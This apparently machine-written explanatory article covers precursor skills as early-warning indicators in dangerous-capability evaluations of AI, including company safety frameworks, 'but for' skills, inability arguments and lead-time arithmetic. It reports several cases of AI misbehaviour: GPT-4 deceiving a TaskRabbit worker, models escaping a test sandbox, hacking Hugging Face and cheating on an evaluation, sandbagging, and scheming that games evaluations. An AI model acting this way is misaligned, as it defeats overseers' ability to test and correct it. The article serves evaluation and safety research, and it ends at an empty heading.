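# Precursor skills as leading indicators of dangerous AI capabilities

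## Dangerous capabilities and the need for early warning

Dangerous-capability evaluations test artificial intelligence (AI) models for abilities that could lead to harm on a very large scale, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests. A direct test shows whether a model has the dangerous ability now. Many evaluators want earlier warning, so they also measure skills that they expect a model to acquire first, such as planning over many steps or using software tools. Such a skill is called a *precursor*, and the dangerous ability is the *target capability*. Evaluators hope that precursor scores will serve as a *leading indicator*, a measurement that changes before the thing it helps to predict.

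### How developers build and test a model

These models are large neural networks, which consist of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network an immense amount of text and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

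*Pretraining loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next token over a long stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. Loss falls smoothly as training increases, which makes it a convenient measure of a model's progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first safety framework from the developer of the Claude models, lists loss on a test set as one way to track a model's growth between evaluations. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show whether the model can write a working attack on a computer system.

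*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, selected set of data to adapt a model to a task or shape its behavior, for example so that it refuses harmful requests. An *agent* is an AI system that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, which lets researchers compare models.

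A model's score on a capability test depends on the tester as well as the model. *Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to perform as well as it can, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to write out its intermediate steps. Safety training can also hide an ability, because the model may refuse a task and a careless tester may record the refusal as a failure. Anthropic warned of such false negatives in 2023. Underestimating a model matters because someone who steals it, or a determined user, may later put in the effort that the tester did not.

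### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

An impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger therefore depends partly on who is using the model. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to a person without centrifuges but more useful to a state that has them. Evaluators therefore try to measure how much more a person can do with the model than with a search engine and textbooks.

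*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) separates whether a model could do harm from whether it would, which it assigns to alignment evaluations that test how a model is inclined to use its abilities. For capabilities, its deliberately pessimistic rule of thumb is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

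Capture-the-flag is a common cybersecurity exercise. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the agent succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the text. The exercise is simple to score and harms no real organisation. It can also test how much a model helps people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sketches a test in which people enter a hacking challenge with a version of ChatGPT that can run commands, and the evaluator measures how much their scores rise.

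Biology is harder to test because no responsible evaluator will ask volunteers to produce a dangerous pathogen, so researchers use safer tasks that resemble parts of the work. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. A high score on a written plan is therefore weak evidence that someone can complete the bench work.

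An early example for autonomous action is a test of self-proliferation, a model's ability to acquire money and computing power and keep copies of itself running. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent evaluator METR, ran such a test on GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. During the test, GPT-4 generated deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. OpenAI sketched more mundane tests the same year, of whether a model can buy server space or find and complete a freelance job.

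### Why a test of the finished model can come too late

Suppose a developer tests a model shortly before release and finds that it has a target capability. The developer can still hold back the release, which is valuable, but several things may already have gone wrong.

One reason for early warning is that the safeguards do not exist yet. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that many of the measures it would need at high levels of risk, such as hardened security, "require adequate lead time to implement". *Lead time* is the time, or the amount of further training, between a warning and the arrival of the target capability. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, its staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, revise their estimates, and project that the next model will reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk within six months, once its training ends. The company then has six months to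 secure the model, and it must stop the training if it cannot.

Half a year of warning would not always be enough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, listed a level of protection that would prevent users from accessing a dangerous capability at all, and described how to achieve this technically as an open research problem. Anthropic likewise acknowledged that its higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs. Because no one can schedule a breakthrough, developers may need years of warning to build these safeguards.

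A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can fine-tune it to undo its trained refusals. Anthropic judged in 2023 that an attacker could almost certainly do this fine-tuning for less than one percent of the original training cost. It therefore treated merely possessing a powerful model as a source of risk, separate from any risk in offering it to customers. A test in the last weeks before release cannot reduce the risk of theft during the earlier period, when the files were already on the company's servers.

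Developers also use their models in-house before the public sees them. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of a coding assistant that inserts subtle flaws into its developer's own software. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that companies put more emphasis on earlier testing and on forecasting their next models' capabilities, instead of adding more tests before release. At a minimum, METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

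An incident in July 2026 bore this out. OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, models had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models still in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days agents had rebuilt the coordination channel. An early warning is therefore of limited use if the response fixes only the immediate flaws.

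Testing earlier does not fully solve the problem if evaluators still test only for the dangerous capability itself. A model that fails all ten difficult network intrusions in a test scores zero, and evaluators cannot tell from that score whether success is one training run away or five. They need a measure that changes while the model still lacks the target capability. They could use easier versions of the same task or scores on its component skills.

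Acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who move too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. A company deciding whether to pause a training run faces the same dilemma. A *false alarm*, in which the indicator gives a warning but the target capability does not arrive, can lead the company to delay a useful product for nothing. In a *miss*, the capability arrives without a warning. An indicator sensitive enough to avoid every miss will probably raise many false alarms.

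### Where the idea of measuring upstream skills came from

Much of the vocabulary dates from May 2023, when 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed that developers test for risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Shevlane et al., 2023). *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) summarised the proposal for a general audience.

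The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. Seven are plainly harmful in the wrong hands: cyber-offence, deception, manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, self-proliferation, and building further AI systems with dangerous abilities. The other two, long-horizon planning and *situational awareness*, harm no one on their own. Long-horizon planning is making and revising plans with many dependent steps. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what stage of development or use it is in, and its ability to apply that knowledge to itself. Shevlane and colleagues included situational awareness because it would help a misaligned system evade human oversight, and they expected the most dangerous situations to involve several capabilities together. They left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although they granted that these might matter too.

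The paper lists all nine capabilities in one table and does not divide them into precursors and targets. Its early warning was to come from weaker models. Before a large training run, developers would test models from previous runs and smaller experimental ones, try to forecast the planned model's results, and then repeat the tests at intervals during training. This method gives the same test to an earlier model, whereas using a precursor means testing a different skill, which requires an extra assumption about how the two skills are related. Shevlane and colleagues recognized that their method could miss some abilities that appear only at larger scale, because small models give no hint of them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the unexpected arrival of dangerous capabilities as one of its main reasons for government oversight.

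The first company frameworks came closer to the idea of precursor skills. In September 2023 Anthropic defined a series of safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and committed to looking for "warning signs" of the next level during a model's training. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at a level defined by early signs of dangerous abilities. A typical sign was that a model could supply information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice.

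OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023 and was more explicit that some abilities must come before others. It described autonomy as a prerequisite for a model to copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources. It also said that a model helping an expert to create a weak new biological or chemical threat would be a "leading indicator" that catastrophic ones might follow. In May 2024, Google DeepMind promised "early warning evaluations" that would flag a dangerous level before a model reached it. It added that assessing risk in any of its chosen domains would necessarily involve measuring skills that cut across them, such as agency, tool use and scientific understanding.

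These documents have since changed. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The central sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports, and an appendix contains notes on the old safety levels. OpenAI included autonomy among the categories it tracked in 2023. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* later classed long-range autonomy as a "research category", an area that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

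The companies wrote precursor skills into policy before there was much evidence that scores on them predict dangerous capabilities. They were fairly open about this. OpenAI called its first risk thresholds speculative, and Google DeepMind described its framework as exploratory. The value of the approach depends on three questions that remained open. The first is what makes a skill a precursor of a particular danger, given that capable models tend to be good at many things at once. The second is whether a model's score on that skill predicts the target capability. The third is how much warning is left if abilities sometimes arrive in sudden jumps.

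## What makes one skill a precursor of another

Evaluators use "precursor" for at least four relations. The earlier skill may be a necessary component of the target capability, an easier version of it, or a correlate that improves for the same underlying reason. Some researchers also look for a mechanism inside the network that forms before the ability appears in the model's behavior. The meaning of a score depends on the relation. Failure can rule out a danger if the skill is a necessary component, but only makes the danger less likely if the skill is a correlate.

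### Four relations behind one word

A *necessary component* is a skill that the target capability requires. For example, a model that breaks into a computer network unaided must be able to issue commands to a computer. If a sound test shows that a model cannot do this, and nothing else issues the commands, the evaluator may conclude that the model cannot carry out the break-in. A high score supports a much weaker conclusion, because the model may still lack every other skill that the break-in requires. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) puts it, strong performance on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or tool use.

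Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises, tests an *easier version* of a dangerous task. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, said it measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber capabilities but does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown software flaws. A high score shows that the model can do some of the work, but the evaluator still has to estimate how much harder the real task is. A low score is strong evidence against the target capability, since an agent that fails at simple break-ins will usually fail at difficult ones. It is not proof, because models can reason at doctoral level on hard problems and still make trivial mistakes on easier ones, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety*.

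Two skills are *correlates* when they improve together because something else improves both. A larger training run may raise a model's scores in law and in chemistry, although neither skill depends on the other. A high law score is then evidence of skill in chemistry and a low one is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. The correlation can break if a developer removes chemistry texts from the training data, because a high law score will then wrongly suggest skill in chemistry. If a developer instead trains a model heavily on chemistry alone, the law score won't reflect the improvement. A general capability index, which merges scores on many benchmarks, is one way to measure the shared cause itself.

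An *internal mechanism* is a part of the network that carries out some computation the ability relies on. If researchers find it before the model improves on any test, they have reason to expect the behavior to follow. They can conclude little from not finding it, because the model may do the computation in a way they do not recognize.

OpenAI's 2023 framework used two of these relations without distinguishing them. It treated autonomy as a component of self-copying, while helping an expert make a weak biological threat is an easier version of helping with a catastrophic one. Mistaking a correlate for a component is probably the most harmful confusion, because the evaluator will then take a low score as proof of safety.

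### "But for" skills and graded zones

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) define precursors as necessary components. They call them "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills "without which a certain action is impossible". The term "but for" comes from law, where a court asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act.

Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs locksmithing, which requires precision, skill with tools and knowledge of locks. More basically, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. But a thief who steals the key does not need locksmithing, though every thief needs some way to perceive the vault. Pistillo and Stix themselves say that a thief with locksmithing abilities is "more effective" than one without, which is a weaker claim than saying the skill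 is necessary. An evaluator can rule out a theft only when the thief lacks a skill that every thief needs.

Pistillo and Stix took their inspiration from event trees, which engineers use to describe accidents at nuclear power plants. According to *Event tree*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the diagram starts with an event that disturbs the plant, then branches according to whether each safety system works, until every branch ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. Pistillo and Stix borrowed the idea that disaster comes at the end of a sequence of steps. But several branches can end in core damage, so engineers also draw fault trees, which, as the NRC's *Top event* explains, identify all the pathways to a system's failure. A skill passes the "but for" test only if it lies on every pathway to the harm, so an evaluator who relies on such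 a skill needs a nearly complete list of pathways.

Nuclear regulators use the word "precursor" more loosely, for conditions that need not be necessary for an accident. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a degraded plant condition counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the increase is at least one in a thousand. The regulator can apply this definition because it has a risk model of each plant from which to calculate the probability. AI developers have no comparable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of company practice by an industry body, notes that AI developers' risk estimates are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering.

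Pistillo and Stix arrange precursors in zones that lead from basic skills to a *red line*, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The chain begins with a model that can reason about itself and achieve goals. The model then becomes able to reason about other people's oversight and the need to undermine it, to act covertly, to do so under strong oversight, and finally to game evaluations unnoticed. Pistillo and Stix offer this chain as a sketch and recommend that later versions link the individual skills in a network.

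Early in the chain, each skill is close to a logical requirement for the next. For example, a model cannot reason about undermining other people's oversight if it cannot reason that other people can affect it. Later links connect easier and harder versions of the same skill, such as acting covertly under weak oversight and then under strong oversight.

The aim was for developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor when they first found it, instead of waiting until a model reached the red line. Pistillo and Stix objected that the thresholds in company frameworks were levels of capability, which are not necessarily causally related skills. It is easy to confuse which skill comes first. Pistillo and Stix themselves list self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of its developer's control), self-improvement and resource acquisition among OpenAI's precursors to autonomy,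 but OpenAI had described autonomy as a prerequisite for all three.

A later paper, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), proposes turning such lists into formal standards. It argues that company thresholds are too vague for outsiders to check, because observers can reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Developers would first agree on a preliminary list through the Frontier Model Forum. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would then refine it, and each company would commit to specific safeguards for the listed skills.

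Pistillo anticipates the objections that nobody understands model capabilities well enough to write the list and that an ISO standard usually takes about three years. Pistillo replies that experts can start with the parts they agree on. This addresses the worry about speed better than the one about accuracy, because experts may agree on a list that is wrong. Five months after the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum reported that companies used thresholds for abilities that could enable extreme harm, but still differed in exactly how they implemented them.

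### The argument from a missing skill

If a target capability requires a skill, any model without the skill also lacks the capability, but a model can have the skill and still lack the capability. Suppose that 12 of 20 models have a necessary skill and 3 of those 12 also have the target capability. The table compares a perfect test for the skill with a test that fails to detect it in one of the three models that have the capability.

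| Test result | Models with the target capability | Models without it | Share with the target capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test: skill found | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Perfect test: skill not found | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| Flawed test: skill found | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Flawed test: skill not found | 1 | 8 | 11% |

The perfect test rules out the target capability with certainty in eight models, but only 3 of its 12 warnings are right. A random model from the 20 has a 15% chance of having the capability, and finding the skill raises this only to 25%. The other nine warnings are false alarms, except where a model's next version acquires the capability. Those warnings are early, and their value depends on the lead time.

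Warnings also become less informative as a skill spreads. If 18 of the 20 models had it, finding it would raise the probability from 15% to only about 17%. The surest "but for" skills tend to give weak warnings for this reason, because they are often very basic, like the thief's ability to see or feel the vault, and most capable models will already have them.

With the flawed test, one wrong result in 20 leads the evaluator to clear a dangerous model, even though the skill is still necessary and all three dangerous models have it. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is now 11%, not much below the 15% the evaluator would have assumed without a test. In general, this chance is the share of models that are dangerous, multiplied by the fraction of those that the test misses and divided by the share of all models that fail the test. Here that is 0.15 × 1/3 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.11.

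The evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone whether this is a miss or the skill was never necessary. More elicitation can help, because the "but for" claim survives if better prompts or extra training bring out the skill. But defenders of the claim can always say that still more elicitation would have found the skill, so evaluators should decide in advance how much elicitation is enough.

Developers already reason this way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using capability tests to argue that a model lacks the abilities needed for misuse, so misuse is implausible and safeguards are unnecessary. This is called an *inability argument*, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines as an attempt to prove that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and faced no obstacles. The argument fails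 if the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it can. This is especially troublesome because the models most able to sandbag may also be the most dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, because a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. If both skills are necessary, the absence of either rules out the harm, and the company cited test results as evidence that the model lacked them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these skills on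 the company's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in actual use.

Their review also challenged the claim that the skills are necessary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes much the same argument for a Gemini coding agent and includes the objection to its premise that an AI without situational awareness can still cause harm.

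### When a tool or a team supplies the skill

A model may not need a skill if the software around it can do the work. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, in which an attacker has to pass through several machines to reach valuable data. Given a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached a valuable target in 3 of the 40 networks. Models set up this way wasted effort on irrelevant steps and often carried out the right steps incorrectly. When Sonnet 4 chose only the broad tasks and specialised programs handled the detailed execution, it succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks.

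Smaller models with the tool also succeeded in most of the networks, and the division of labor mattered more than model size. The attacks used only known vulnerabilities, so the result does not show that the tool helps a model discover new ones. Still, an evaluator who saw Sonnet 4 fail at execution and concluded that it could not attack such networks would have been wrong once someone built the tool. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a similar finding, that small models with well-engineered supporting software can match the leading models on some offensive tasks.

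Reliable execution was still necessary when a tool supplied it, so a defender can still call it a "but for" skill. But the claim now concerns the model together with its tools, and the evaluator has to anticipate tools that do not exist yet. Information can also substitute for a skill. Barrett and colleagues point out that system prompts, stored memory and tool outputs can give a model knowledge of its situation that it did not show in a narrow test. Regulators have partly accounted for this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires developers to examine a model's *affordances*, the access and tools available to it, as well as its capabilities.

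Several models can also divide the skills among themselves. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator combines the results into a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The team may include people, so a model that cannot do physical work may be able to delegate it to them.

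People can misuse models in combination even when each model lacks something a harmful task requires. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes experiments that split harmful tasks between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. The strong model solved the difficult parts that looked harmless. The pair produced vulnerable code and manipulative messages at much higher rates than either model alone, so testing each model separately would have missed what they could do together.

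A group of agents can also become more capable while each member stays the same. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical study, concludes that better communication between agents could be enough to trigger system-wide coordination, which tests of individual agents would not detect. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that evaluators look instead for tasks that a network of agents routinely solves but no member can solve alone.

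### Routes to harm that no human would take

Lists of necessary skills usually come from thinking about how a person would do the harm, but an AI system may do it differently. A machine could open a vault without any knowledge of locks by trying every combination, which a human thief would not do. Google DeepMind based its premise about stealth on this kind of human comparison. It argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their employer, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

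Barrett and colleagues first looked for human cases that contradict the premise. In two such cases, large losses occurred without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million.

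The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because its losses fall below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were also both accidents, whereas a saboteur intends to conceal what they are doing. But the CrowdStrike incident does show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and cause severe damage. A saboteur who has to get past such checks only once may not need exceptional stealth.

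The reviewers add that AI systems differ from employees in ways that weaken the comparison. AI systems act faster and can produce more output than people can review, and copies of the same model may all make the same error. An employee who submitted thousands of changes in a day would attract attention, but this may be routine for a coding agent, which could then get a harmful change through by volume alone, without the cunning a person would need. Barrett and colleagues present this as a gap in the argument and do not demonstrate such an attack.

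The evidence for a "but for" claim, that one skill is necessary for another, is mostly that people looked for other routes and found none, so its strength depends on how thoroughly they looked. The six people on Barrett's team each worked about one day a week for three months, and they found the CrowdStrike case using public records. Evaluators can also test the claim directly by giving a safe version of the target task to models that lack the supposedly necessary skill.

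## The early-warning argument and its premises

A low score on a precursor test reassures a developer only if several further claims are true. The reasoning starts from a test result today and ends with the claim that the developer will have time to respond before a target capability arrives. Written out, it has six premises:

1. The precursor exists, and evaluators can measure it.
2. The test shows what the model can really do.
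3. The precursor appears before the target capability.
4. The gap between the two is long enough for the developer to prepare.
5. Evaluators test often enough to notice the precursor while most of the gap remains.
6. Someone with the power to act on the warning does so.

If all six premises hold, a developer can keep training until the precursor appears and then use the remaining time to build safeguards. The argument depends on every premise, so moderate doubts about each one combine into a much larger doubt about the whole. If each premise had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be only 53%.

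In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that nobody can currently justify the assumptions behind precursor testing. They accept that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but they object to using the result to forecast what later models will do.

### Finding a precursor and measuring it

Evaluators have to name a precursor before they can test for it, which is difficult if an AI system causes harm in a way nobody imagined. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that is also trained on genomic data and might identify biological threats that human experts have missed. Evaluators would have no list of component skills for such a threat.

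A widely recognized precursor may still be hard to define. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which the company described as a possible early warning that AI could automate research in other fields. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the pace at which capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded the case in which AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress does not accelerate. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

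Evaluators can reply that they only need a measure that rises before the full capability appears, and that they can often build one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes tasks of graduated difficulty, scoring systems that give partial credit, and complex challenges split into component skills. With partial credit, a model that completes three of the ten steps in a simulated break-in scores higher than one that completes none. This works well for tasks with clear steps, as hacking often has. It is less useful for measuring the pace of research at a company, which depends on staff, chips and many models at once.

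### Whether the test shows the model's real ability

A test can give evaluators warning only of the abilities it brings out. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. The benchmark includes buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. The Naptime project then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

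If an evaluator had set the alarm threshold at 50%, the original result would have suggested that the model was far below it, when the model was already well above it. The example is dated, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves thought that later models might depend less on scaffolding because developers would train them directly to act as agents. But the example still shows how large the error can be when evaluators put little effort into elicitation.

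A model can also gain skills without any change to its weights, through *in-context learning* from examples or instructions in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model which looks safe because it narrowly fails every component test for a dangerous task might pass them all if given the right material in its prompt.

Evaluators have some advantages over potential attackers. They can work with a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they can fine-tune it on the dangerous task. To rule out misuse, they need only draw out the model's abilities better than a realistic attacker would. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, uses as its standard the effort of a malicious actor who has the full weights and code. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or giving each result an expiry date.

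This reply is weaker for a misaligned model that acts on its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester elicited, or deliberately underperform on the test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, by itself, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. The GPT-4 Turbo example does not fully support a conclusion that broad, because the first test used weak scaffolding, and failure after a serious effort to elicit the ability is stronger evidence. But they are right that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything, so a developer has to leave a safety margin for abilities the test may have missed.

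### Whether the precursor comes first

Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways the expected order can break down. The gap between the precursor and the target capability may be smaller than evaluators thought, so the target appears before the next scheduled test. The two may appear together because a third factor produced both. Or the target may appear without the expected precursor.

Two skills are correlates when a third factor improves both. For example, if a developer begins training its models on long tasks at a command line, the next model may be much better at both planning and breaking into networks. An evaluator waiting for planning to improve first would find both abilities in the same model. Barnett and Thiergart add that a better elicitation method could have the same effect on an existing model, with no new training run to alert anyone.

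A "but for" skill is one without which the target capability is impossible, so a model cannot acquire the target capability before the skill. But it may acquire both in one training run, and evaluators then get no warning even though they were right that the skill was necessary. If a model has the target capability without the precursor, the skill may have been only a correlate, or a tool may have supplied it.

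The main reply is that a thorough test of the finished model gives evaluators a second chance to find the ability before release. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for misuse, as long as nobody steals the weights first. They do not accept it for a powerful misaligned model, which could cause a disaster during training or internal use. Precursor tests are therefore most valuable for risks from autonomous AI, where a missing precursor also does the most harm.

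Developers can also reply that progress has been fairly gradual so far. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its imprecise forecasts posed minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, although it might need quantitative predictions later. It has since become more cautious about risks from misaligned models, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

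### How much warning is left

Even when the precursor comes first, the developer may not have enough time to use the warning. A simple formula gives the time to spare:

usable warning = (gap ÷ rate of progress) − testing interval − preparation time

The gap is the difference between the score at which the evaluator raises the alarm and the score at which the target capability appears. Dividing the gap by the rate of progress gives the time a model series takes to cross it. The formula subtracts the full testing interval because, in the worst case, a model reaches the alarm score just after a test and nobody notices until the next one. Preparation time is how long the developer needs to build and check the safeguards.

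In an example with invented numbers, the gap is 14 points on a general capability index, models gain 14 points a year, evaluators test every 4 months, and the safeguards take 6 months to finish. Models cross the gap in 12 months. Subtracting the 4 months between tests and the 6 months for safeguards leaves 2 months of usable warning. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, models cross the gap in 6 months and the developer finishes the safeguards 4 months too late.

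A doubling of development speed is realistic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential company data. According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The table applies these speeds to the invented example.

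| Rate of progress | Time to cross the gap | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 12 months | 2 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 9.2 months | None (0.8 months too late) |
| 2 times as fast | 6 months | None (4 months too late) |
| 3 times as fast | 4 months | None (6 months too late) |

In this example, any speed-up of more than 20% uses up the spare time. Better elicitation can also use up the spare time. A new tool that raised every model's effective score by 3 points would shrink the gap to 11 points, which models would cross in 9.4 months at the original speed. The safeguards would be about two weeks late.

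More frequent testing helps only up to a point. If models improved twice as fast, they would cross the gap in 6 months, which is as long as the safeguards take to build, so even daily tests would leave no margin. The developer would have to set the warning at a lower score, build the safeguards before any warning, or slow development.

Frequent testing can also keep developers from improving their tests. Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 for this reason. A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by using two kinds of test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days, while closer tests of the skills a user would need to cause serious harm can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if they turn up something worrying. Running the quick tests often and the thorough ones when a score jumps shortens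 the interval, but the quick tests have to be sensitive enough to detect the jump.

A developer can also schedule tests by progress instead of by the calendar. *Effective compute* combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, which let a developer train a better model with the same chips. Under METR's template, a developer retests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the fourfold increase and the test both come in half the time. In the invented example, the interval would shrink from 4 months to 2, and the safeguards would be 2 months late instead of 4. They would still be late because preparation time doesn't shrink unless the safeguard work speeds up too.

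### Misses, false alarms and where to set the alarm

Once an indicator has a track record, researchers can count its errors. The miss rate is the share of the target capability's arrivals that came without a warning. The false-alarm rate, as used here, is the share of warnings that were false alarms. Counting false alarms requires a deadline for the capability to arrive, since without one a defender of the indicator can always say that the capability is still coming.

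Suppose an indicator has given ten warnings. The target capability followed within a year in six cases, and it also arrived twice without warning. The miss rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%, and the false-alarm rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If two of the six correct warnings came too late to prepare, the developer was unready in 4 cases out of 8. An average lead time may not reveal those late warnings, so researchers should also report how many warnings came early enough to be useful.

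A developer can get earlier warnings by widening the safety margin, which means acting at a lower score. In the capability index example, keeping 2 months of usable warning at double speed would take a gap of 28 points instead of 14. A wider margin also produces more false alarms, as any more sensitive indicator does.

The number of false alarms a developer should accept depends on what an alarm triggers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests erring toward selecting too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. That is sensible when an alarm leads only to another test. A false alarm that halts a training run is far more disruptive, and people who have seen several false alarms may stop trusting the indicator. Developers can reduce this problem by setting a series of thresholds, with higher scores triggering more disruptive responses.

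### How frameworks build the argument in

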